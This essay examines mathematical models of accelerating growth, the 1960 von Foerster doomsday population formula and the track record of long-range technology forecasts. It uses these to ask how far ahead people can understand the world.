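The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = 1 / (e · a · x(0)^e), when x becomes infinite. Since a·x(0)^e is the initial growth rate, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of e and the initial growth rate. For something now growing by 2 per cent a year, that is 50 years if e = 1, 500 years if e = 0.1 and 5,000 years if e = 0.01. Any positive feedback produces a finite end date, but weak feedback can put it so far off that nobody could tell the curve from an exponential.

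When e = 1 the solution is x = C / (T − t), where T is the end date and C is a constant. For x to grow K-fold, the time left has to shrink to 1/K of what it was, so

H = (1 − 1/K)(T − t)

With K = 30, the horizon is always about 97 per cent of the time left. It is 29 years when 30 years remain, 353 days when one year remains, and five days when just over five days remain. Weaker feedback gives a smaller share, 1 − K^(−e), which is about 29 per cent for e = 0.1.

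Under hyperbolic growth, a relative threshold therefore behaves almost like a fixed date. If T is 2030, people in 1730 can understand the future as far as 2020, and people in 2000 can understand it as far as 2029. The two groups live 270 years apart, but their limits differ by only nine years. This looks a lot like Vinge's picture, but it doesn't assume greater minds, and Kelly's objection that an exponential has no special point does not apply to it.

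However, no real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must stop following the curve before T. If it does so thirty years early, the horizon never shrinks to months, let alone days. Something close to this happened with the best-known example of hyperbolic growth.

### The population formula that ended on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in which world population reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They calculated the date as 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, plus or minus five and a half years (IBTimes UK, *End of the World Prediction*). 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

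The reasoning behind the formula was serious. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that creatures who can communicate are different because they form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people would then make a stronger coalition, and the growth rate would rise with numbers. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. With t as the year, and in the notation that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) uses for it, the result was

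P(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the hyperbola C / (T − t). The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for two thousand years of data. The three also calculated that, from the population figures of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

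World population kept up with the formula for longer than one might expect. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead at the halfway point, which he puts in 1994, while IBTimes UK has it falling behind around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* places the divergence in the late 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the others unless it refers to the trend rather than the total.

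By then the growth the formula described had long since ended. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". IBTimes UK reports that the annual growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963. The formula gives only 1.6 per cent for that year, so the actual population rose above the formula's figure. The formula took thirty years to catch up, as its growth rate rose and the actual rate fell.

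For July 2026 the formula gives more than 500 billion people, whereas the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected 8.2 billion for that month and United Nations estimates are about 8.3 billion. Judged by total population alone, the hyperbola seemed intact until the 1990s, although its mechanism had failed in the 1960s. The growth rate gives much earlier warning than the total, which is a good reason to distrust any argument for continued acceleration that rests on how well a level fits a curve.

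Von Foerster thought the outcome could be avoided and proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to slightly more than two children. No government built one for the world, but families got smaller anyway. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* gives the world average as four children per woman in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 now. The UN expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau expects 10.6 billion in 2092.

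Later fits also show how poorly the data determine an end date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) fits a similar hyperbola that ends around 2040 and agrees well with population before 2000. Yakovenko, using data up to 2023, gets 2030. He also describes how Johansen and Sornette earlier tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found that the exponent moved only from 0.88 to 1.14. All three exponents are so close to 1 that the fit gives little reason to prefer one date over another.

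Yakovenko also finds that the hyperbola ending in 2030 describes only the years from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a slower accelerating curve with an end date of 3130. Around 1693 the yearly increase quadrupled, which moved the end date eleven centuries closer. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the mass burning of fossil fuels. If this is right, a demographer in 1690 with perfect data would have put the end date more than a thousand years too late, and the claims about Charlemagne and Elizabeth were much too generous.

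In his own forecast, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of growing to infinity. The UN's current estimate is already higher than that, though he fitted his forecast to the World Bank's figures, which are slightly lower. His peak would also come more than fifty years earlier than the one in official projections.

### Kremer, Roodman and the quality of the data

Von Foerster did not explain in detail why more people should mean faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everybody can then use it. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology increases population until income falls back to subsistence. Population then rises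 in step with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which gives the equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+e) with e = 1.

Kremer compared growth rates with population levels as far back as a million years ago and found that they had risen together for most of that time. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By about 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. His model implies this ordering, but there are only five regions, and they differed in many ways besides size.

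The model also explains why growth stopped following the hyperbola. Once incomes rise far enough above subsistence, people have fewer children, and additional output no longer produces additional inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of the singularity. He suggests that AI might revive it by restoring the feedback loop, because money could buy machine researchers without the wait for children to grow up.

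*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, models economic output instead of population. Roodman fitted an accelerating curve with random shocks to estimates of world output over thousands of years. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, reports that extrapolating the curve implies infinite growth this century. In *This Can't Go On*, he interprets "infinite" as the fastest growth possible before the economy hits its limits. He also notes that people still dispute whether Roodman fitted the right shape.

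Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the main case against it in the same year, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* His main objection was that population and output figures for the period before about 1500 are largely guesswork, and the evidence for a long, smooth acceleration depends heavily on them. Without those figures, the data mainly show one large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. Feedback between people and ideas could explain that, but so could a single transition from slow to fast growth that need never happen again.

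The break that Yakovenko finds near 1693 looks more like Garfinkel's single transition than one continuous hyperbola. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because Yakovenko's figures before 1800 are also historical reconstructions. Garfinkel's argument weakens the case for any particular end date, but it doesn't rule out another acceleration in growth, and a history of abrupt transitions also matters for the horizon.

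### A new growth mode

In his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson had already described history as a series of transitions. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed. The doubling time for industry was 6.3 years, but the world economy has never grown that fast for long because, in Hanson's fit, it is still a mixture of farming and industry.

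Each new mode was therefore between 140 and 250 times faster than the previous one. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days, and Hanson's summary figure was about two weeks. He thought the pattern only weakly suggested that such a mode might appear within the next century. That caution seems right, since there have been only two transitions to generalise from, and the date of the first comes from the guesswork that Garfinkel objects to.

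The horizon is constant within each mode, at about 1.1 million years for hunters and 4,500 years for farmers. In Hanson's next mode, with a doubling time of two weeks, people could still understand the world 69 days ahead. A five-day horizon would need a doubling time of one day. Getting there from the current 6.3 years would take a jump about nine times as large as the bigger of the two so far.

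These figures assume constant growth, so they mislead anyone who lives shortly before a transition. World output grew thirtyfold in less than three centuries after 1700, but a farmer in 1700 who assumed that growth would continue as before would have put the horizon at 4,500 years. Suppose that output now doubles every 15 years until 2036 and every two weeks after that. People in 2026 would calculate a horizon of 74 years from their own growth rate. Their real horizon would be ten years and two months, because output would grow about 1.6 times in the first ten years and complete the thirtyfold increase in the next 59 days.

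A new growth mode could take people by surprise even though the true horizon never shrinks by more than one day per day. The new mode may not show up in earlier figures at all, in which case extrapolating them gives no warning. Under hyperbolic growth, by contrast, people can estimate the end date well in advance from the rising growth rate.

### Growth that levels off

All of these patterns assume that nothing stops the growth. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks something always does. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that apparent exponentials in nature and society are the early parts of S-curves, which start slowly, steepen and then flatten out below a ceiling. The standard S-curve is the logistic

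X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t0)))

where M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Growth here is proportional both to how much has already happened and to how much remains. A rumour spreads in this way: at first few people know it and can pass it on, and at the end few are left to tell. While X is far below M the curve is practically an exponential with growth rate a.

For a quantity that has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the horizon is

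H = (1/a) · ln( K(1 − p) / (1 − Kp) )

When p is tiny, the horizon is about ln K / a. It lengthens as p grows and becomes infinite once p reaches 1/K, because the quantity can never again grow K-fold. With K = 30 and an early doubling time of 15 years, the horizon is 74 years at the start, 81 years at 1 per cent of the ceiling and 123 years at 3 per cent. Above 3.3 per cent, people could understand every later world.

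Modis tries to estimate how much growth usually remains when people begin to find a trend dramatic. He calculates that an S-curve visibly diverges from the matching exponential, with a gap of 15 per cent, when it reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling. That leaves about a sevenfold increase to come. His historical cases leave more. Cumulative oil production in the United States from 1859 to 1951 fits an exponential about as well as an S-curve. But when cars had replaced horses in the early 1930s, production was at 7 per cent of the ceiling, which leaves a factor of 14. He puts world population at 8 per cent of its ceiling when the population explosion began in the mid-nineteenth century. If no trend that matters ever has more than a factor of 14 left, a threshold of K = 30 can never be reached.

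The weak step in his argument is the claim that a process below 10 per cent of its final size cannot have a serious impact on society. His example is tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat, but microprocessors are a counterexample. Computers had already transformed offices by the mid-1990s, when a leading chip held a few million transistors. A leading chip held about 3 billion in 2012, so the earlier chips were at a small fraction of 1 per cent of any ceiling he could have had in mind.

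Some of his ceilings have also turned out to be too low. He expected the number of transistors per chip to grow by less than a further factor of eight, but processors with more than 100 billion transistors have since gone on sale. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent within ten years, although he thought Africa, China and India would eventually push it higher. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's people were online.

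Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and argues that a new technology takes over when the old one's curve flattens. Modis replies that the whole succession also follows an S-curve, so it must flatten too. Both claims can be true, since the two disagree about how high the final ceiling is, and the record of particular technologies provides little evidence about that.

Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He doesn't claim that this is strictly impossible, but he thinks it far more likely that growth of a few per cent a year will end before then. He also cites a similar calculation that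 energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would reach the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Faster growth would hit the same limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every year could continue doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most about 20 years. A five-day horizon requires the economy to double every day, which would bring it to the limit in about eight months. So if the horizon follows economic output, it could stay at five days only briefly before lengthening again. The limits are still distant enough to allow such a period, because today's economy could grow thirtyfold more than forty times in succession before it ran out of atoms.

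The table compares the four patterns at K = 30. For patterns that need a starting point, the assumed initial doubling time for capability is 15 years.

| Pattern of growth | What happens to the horizon | Examples | When it is five days long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate doubles every decade from 2000 | Shrinks but never reaches zero | 26 years in 2000, 26 days in 2100 | About 2124 |
| Hyperbolic, with e = 1 | Always 97 per cent of the time left | 29 years with 30 years left | Just over five days before the end date |
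| Successive exponential modes | Constant within a mode, shorter when a faster one is coming | 74 years now, 69 days if output doubles every two weeks | Only in a mode that doubles about once a day |
| S-curve | Lengthens, then becomes unlimited | 123 years at 3 per cent of the ceiling | Never |

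## How well have people understood worlds decades ahead of them?

People have been poor at predicting the world a few decades ahead, but there is little sign that they would have failed to understand it. The evidence on prediction is fairly good because researchers have scored old forecasts, while the evidence on understanding consists mostly of thought experiments and historians' readings of old texts.

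### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate every item on a five-point scale. The ratings were 1 ("Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent were.

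*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst of these forecasts. Experts gave their highest marks to cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst were nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, cheap ground-based missile defence, and two entries on human hibernation.

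Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while no more than 50 per cent were correct in any of the other eight fields. He thought forecasters do best where there is a sustained trend, with falling costs that bring in more people and lead to further innovation.

This result counts against the idea that fast growth makes the future hard to foresee. Computing was the fastest-growing field on the list, and in the simple model with K = 30, processor speed gives a horizon of only seven years. Yet Kahn and Wiener's 33-year forecasts were most accurate in computing. If growth is steady, a forecaster can extend the trend and ask what people would do with the result.

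It's hard to say how impressive 45 per cent is. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same items, so there is no baseline. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also too vague to score with much confidence. Still, it seems clear that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list, and Muehlhauser argues they meant that this share would come true.

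A list of expected innovations also counts as wrong only when something on it fails to happen, not when it omits something that does. For foresight, omissions matter as much as false alarms. Some may be unavoidable if, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued, nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. The hit rates below don't measure omissions either.

### How much depends on the scorer

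Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published by The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 of the 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the 2009 predictions to volunteers, who judged about half of them right and half wrong. Some of the gap comes from vague wording. A commenter on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that only charitable readers will call a vague prediction basically true. The same commenter adds that misunderstanding lowers the forecaster's score, because a prediction garbled at random will usually be false. A scorer who requires every clause of a compound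 prediction to be right will also give far lower marks than one who scores each sentence separately.

Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned about 3,000 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecidable, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Kurzweil's predictions in the same book were therefore right about half the time at ten years and about a quarter of the time at twenty. The drop may partly reflect a difference in subjects as well as the longer horizon. Many of the failed predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to fool people about who was in the room.

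Forecasters like Kahn and Kurzweil may be famous partly because they got some things right, so their records may overstate how well people predict the future. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this problem in *The track record of futurists seems fine* by asking the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three thought hard about the future and made many predictions in their nonfiction, but they are famous for their stories. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". One of the better efforts is Asimov's 1964 article about the world of 2014, in which he wrote that people would use phone screens to see the person they were calling, study documents and read passages from books. Readers have disputed many of the individual verdicts, so the general conclusion is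 more reliable than any exact percentage.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did hardly better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same did no better than predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and those effects are a good deal of what makes a later world strange.

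### Does foresight fade with distance?

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as forecasts for nearer dates. Of 761 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them reports by governments and the United Nations, she could check 435. The success rate was 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent beyond that. If there were a sharp limit to foresight at, say, twenty years, the last figure should be much lower than the others.

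The method partly explains why these numbers are so flat. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, Mullins counted it as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by three years, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. The long forecasts also came from different documents than the short ones and dealt with different subjects. Her result therefore means only that longer forecasts aren't much less accurate when the allowed error grows in proportion to the forecast period.

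Subject and method made more difference. Forecasts about population succeeded 41 per cent of the time and those about the economy 18 per cent. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for those that relied on expert opinion, but all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study. Some forecasts in that study were hard to score because what they predicted had already happened. One predicted a lightweight personal rocket weapon for 1984, although soldiers had been using bazookas since 1942. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study that scored these forecasts, warns in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that imprecise wording makes such results difficult to learn from.

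The psychologist Philip Tetlock had the advantage of asking the questions himself, so he could word them clearly and ask for numerical probabilities. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change.

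The score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table gives the average scores, along with those of a rule that always predicts no change.

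| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists and others alike | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Errors grew with distance, partly because more borders change in 25 years than in five, so even the "no change" rule does worse. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and his colleagues used a score that depends only on how well people separated the events that happened from those that did not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Nuclear specialists' scores fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, other forecasters' from 0.93 to 0.89, and scores for forecasts about borders from 0.86 to 0.75. In their 25-year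 forecasts, the specialists on average gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did test nuclear weapons, chances of between 71 and 75 per cent, while the other forecasters gave them just over 50.

These results are remarkable for forecasts 25 years ahead, but the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also think it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president that far in advance. The samples were tiny, with only four specialists in 1988. The specialists gave Iran a 52 per cent chance of having a declared nuclear weapon. Had Iran got one and set off a regional arms race, the specialists' lead over the others could have vanished.

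There is no single limit to how far ahead people can forecast. Over twenty-five years, they could forecast nuclear proliferation well, had more trouble with borders, and had no realistic chance of naming future presidents. Where accuracy falls with time, it falls gradually, at a rate that depends mostly on the subject.

### The traveller from 1750

A correct forecast is also evidence of comprehension, since a forecaster has to grasp a thing to describe it. Asimov's readers in 1964 had no trouble understanding the idea of reading a book on a telephone. But a failed forecast is not evidence that the forecaster could not have understood what happened. Mullins's team found forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union for dates after both countries had ceased to exist, and about gross national product, a measure that had gone out of use. The forecasters could not have known about these changes,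 but someone could have explained the break-up of the Soviet Union to Herman Kahn in an afternoon, and he would have understood it well enough to ask intelligent questions.

The best-known argument that people can't understand a world too far ahead of their own comes from the blogger Tim Urban. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present and showing him cars, aeroplanes and conversations across an ocean. Urban thinks the man might die of shock. If the man then went home and brought someone from 1500 to 1750, that visitor would be surprised by many things but would survive. To find someone who would die of shock, he would have to go back to about 12,000 BC and fetch a hunter-gatherer who had never seen a city. The hunter-gatherer, in turn, would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language.

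Urban calls each of these spans a Die Progress Unit. They shorten from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred. He suggests that if Kurzweil is right, the next one might take only a couple of decades.

The ordering is plausible, since more changed in ordinary life between 1750 and 2015 than between 1500 and 1750. But the dates are guesses, too rough to extrapolate from. If 12,000 BC, 1750 and 2015 lie one unit apart on a hyperbola with e = 1, then a person from 2015 should have been dying of shock by 2020. This is because the time left before the hyperbola's end date must shrink by the same factor in each interval, and the only end date that works is early 2020. The time left then goes from about 14,020 years to 270 and then to 5.2, a factor of 52 each time.

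Shock is also a flawed measure of understanding, because it depends on how suddenly someone meets a new thing, and it wears off. A better test is how well the man from 1750 would understand the world after a month or a year of patient explanation. Many of the things that would frighten him have purposes he already knows. For example, an aeroplane carries people, and a telephone carries speech. He might find it harder to understand why people no longer defer to a bishop, or what a software company sells, but it seems he could learn these through long conversations, in a way that a five-year-old could not learn what a mortgage is.

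*The Perils of Prediction* proposes a different test, in which Benjamin Franklin gets a list of possible inventions and has to say which ones people now use. He would probably do badly, since few people would guess, for example, that a New York airport still uses falcons to keep birds off its runways. This tests foresight rather than understanding, because Franklin could understand every item on the list and still fail.

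A few people have lived through something close to Urban's thought experiment. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974, 29 years after the war had ended. By the time he came home, Japan had gone from ruins to one of the largest economies in the world. He disliked it and within about a year left to raise cattle in Brazil, but he later returned and opened a nature school for Japanese children. Ishi, the last known survivor of the Yahi people of California, faced a larger change. He lived mostly in hiding until 1911, when he was about fifty, and spent his remaining years at a museum in San Francisco, where he learned to ride streetcars and shop. According to the anthropologists who knew him, the crowds impressed him more than the tall buildings.

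Two cases prove very little, and getting by in a city is a lower standard than understanding it. Both men also arrived with some knowledge of the world they were entering. Onoda had seen newspapers in the jungle, though he dismissed them as enemy tricks, and Ishi had watched settlers and their trains from a distance. Still, if a gap of thirty years were enough to make a world incomprehensible, Onoda should have been lost in Tokyo, but by his own account he understood it and didn't like it.

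### When expectation parted from experience

Historians have asked when people stopped expecting the future to resemble the past. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck dated the change in Europe to about 1750 to 1850. In the essay collection *Futures Past* (1979), he distinguishes a "space of experience", what people know from their own and earlier lives, from a "horizon of expectation", what they think is coming. For a peasant in 1600, the two nearly coincided. Christians expected the Last Judgement, but because it would end history, it didn't affect what they expected before then. Educated people read ancient historians for practical advice because they assumed similar situations would recur.

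One of Koselleck's examples is Albrecht Altdorfer's 1529 painting of Alexander the Great's victory over the Persians, made more than 1,800 years after the battle. Altdorfer made the Persians look like the Turks who besieged Vienna that same year, and apparently saw no great difference between the two periods. When the critic Friedrich Schlegel described the painting less than three centuries later, he saw it as the product of a vanished age. Koselleck suggests that Schlegel felt further in time from Altdorfer than Altdorfer had felt from Alexander.

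Most of Koselleck's other evidence is about how the use of words changed. German writers began to speak of "progress" and "history" in the singular, as if each were one process, and "revolution", which had suggested a return to an earlier state, came to mean a break with it. He also quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that the past had stopped throwing light on the future. A farmer in 1700 who predicted the future from past growth would have been badly wrong. Koselleck describes the period when people discovered this kind of mistake.

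They lost the use of precedent as a method of foresight. Koselleck doesn't claim that people in 1750 could not have understood 1850 if someone had explained it to them. His sources also come from an educated minority, who may have noticed the change much earlier or later than everyone else.

The philosopher Hermann Lübbe made a claim much closer to that of a shrinking horizon, which he called *Gegenwartsschrumpfung*, the contraction of the present. He argued that as people produce more innovations each year, they have to go back fewer years to reach a world that seems strange, and can expect conditions to stay roughly the same for fewer years ahead. He thought the modern enthusiasm for museums compensated for this, since people who lose touch with the past so quickly want to preserve it.

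For the present to contract, the percentage growth rate of innovation has to rise, and Lübbe offers no measurement of that. A rising number of innovations is not enough, because steady exponential growth also produces more of them every year but leaves the horizon the same length. There are also other reasons to build museums, most obviously greater wealth.

### Henry Adams's dates

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration more than a century before Urban. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907, he estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He derived a "law of acceleration" from this and predicted that Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power and "think in complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind". He thought the nineteenth century would look as childish to them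 as the fourth.

A quantity that doubles every ten years grows about a thousandfold in a century. The world's energy use grew only about tenfold in the twentieth century, and more efficient engines account for far less than the remaining factor of a hundred.

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, written in 1909, Adams made a bolder claim: each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. A final "ethereal" phase would last about four more years and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

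Both dates have passed, but the rule was flawed from the start. A law of nature must give the same prediction whatever unit of time is used, and this rule's prediction changes with the unit. The square root of 300 years is 17.3 years. The same 300 years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electrical phase would end in 1905. Counting in centuries would extend it to 2073.

Adams is more persuasive as a witness. Born in 1838 and educated at Harvard, he wrote that in most things that mattered an American boy of 1854 stood nearer to the year 1 than to the year 1900. He was describing his own lifetime, and he complained that his schooling had been no use to him. He wrote at length about failing to keep up with the physics of radium and X-rays. But younger people followed it well, and schools were soon teaching it, so his difficulty came from his training rather than from the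 limits of human understanding.

### A singularity that is already over

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the close of 1918. In his view, this period had the features people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses could not extrapolate. Daily life, social organisation and ways of thinking changed beyond recognition, and distance no longer constrained people as it always had. People came to depend on machines. Vast inhuman systems for processing information, in the form of markets and bureaucracies, appeared and took in more and more of the world.

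Shalizi introduces the idea that the century before 1918 was a singularity as a "semi-crank pet notion", but it makes a good test case. If he is right, people have already been through one. They failed to foresee it, as one would expect from Koselleck. But it took several generations, most people adapted as they went, and historians can now explain it to undergraduates. Vinge would presumably reply that it lacked the central feature he expected, minds greater than human ones. Shalizi's answer is that markets and bureaucracies calculate ceaselessly without being intelligent in any way we would recognise. Whether that meets Vinge's condition depends on what counts as a mind, not on how fast the world changed.

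In *Vico's Singularity*, the political scientist Henry Farrell treats current debates about the singularity as footnotes to the confusion that the industrial revolution produced. He thinks AI makes it nearly impossible to ignore that humans have built a world they do not understand. If understanding a world means knowing how its economy and institutions work, people may well not understand today's world, but they didn't understand theirs in 1918 either, and probably not in 1850. By that standard, how far ahead people can understand has been zero for a long time, so accelerating change can't reduce it.

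### Constant, shrinking or neither?

Later forecasters have not obviously done worse than earlier ones at similar distances, as they should have if foresight had shrunk a great deal over the past century. Wise found that less than half of the predictions from 1890 to 1940 came true. The figure for Kahn and Wiener's 33-year forecasts was about 45 per cent, and when Mullins checked 32 items from the same book under different rules, she got 38 per cent. These results are consistent with foresight having stayed the same, but the questions and scoring differ so much between studies that it could have halved without anyone being able to tell.

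The distance ahead that people can understand has clearly shrunk over the long run. A farmer in 3000 BC could have understood the life of a farmer two thousand years later with little help, and nobody would say that of someone from 1750 and the world of 3750. Most of the shrinkage seems to have come with industry, which fits Hanson's picture of separate growth modes better than a picture of smooth contraction. There is no comparable evidence that the distance has shrunk further since about 1850. Lübbe asserts that it has and Urban extrapolates to a further contraction, but neither measures it.

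The record also makes a comprehension horizon of only two or three decades seem unlikely. Over the past two centuries, educated adults could apparently have understood the world fifty years ahead of them, and perhaps a hundred, if someone had explained it. Anyone who thinks that people today could not understand the 2050s therefore has to show that progress is now much faster than it was in 1900 or 1967.

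## Is change speeding up now?

Whether change is speeding up depends on the measure. World output and productivity are growing no faster than in the 1960s, but AI systems have been improving faster since about 2024 than before. None of the usual measures directly tracks how hard the world is to understand, though some come much closer than others.

### Output, productivity and inventions

World output grew by about 4.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison. Growth has averaged a little over 3 per cent since then, and the International Monetary Fund's figures for recent years are similar. If the horizon followed world output, it would have lengthened. With K = 30, it would have been 71 years during the post-war boom and would be about 115 years at 3 per cent growth.

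Output is a weak guide to how easily people can understand the future, though. Much of the post-war boom came from rebuilding, and from poorer countries adopting what richer ones already had. An American in 1950 could easily have understood a future Japan where refrigerators were common.

Productivity comes closer to measuring new technology. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines cannot explain, grew by 1.89 per cent a year in the United States between 1920 and 1970. It grew about a third as fast between 1970 and 2014, despite a brief revival around 2000 that he credits to computers and the internet. American output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since 1947.

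Gordon thinks the great inventions of the late nineteenth century mattered more than later ones, and that many of them could happen only once. Travel, for example, sped up from the pace of a horse to the speed of a jet airliner by 1958, and ordinary airliners have flown no faster since. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he asks readers to choose between keeping only what was invented up to 2002, and keeping the latest decade's inventions too, including Facebook and the iPad, but giving up running water and indoor toilets. Gordon says audiences laugh because the first option is so obviously better.

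But the choice compares how useful inventions are, not how hard they are to understand. A visitor from 1850 would see the point of a flush toilet within a minute, but might need a week to understand why people post photographs of their meals online. So puzzling inventions could become more common even if useful ones became rarer.

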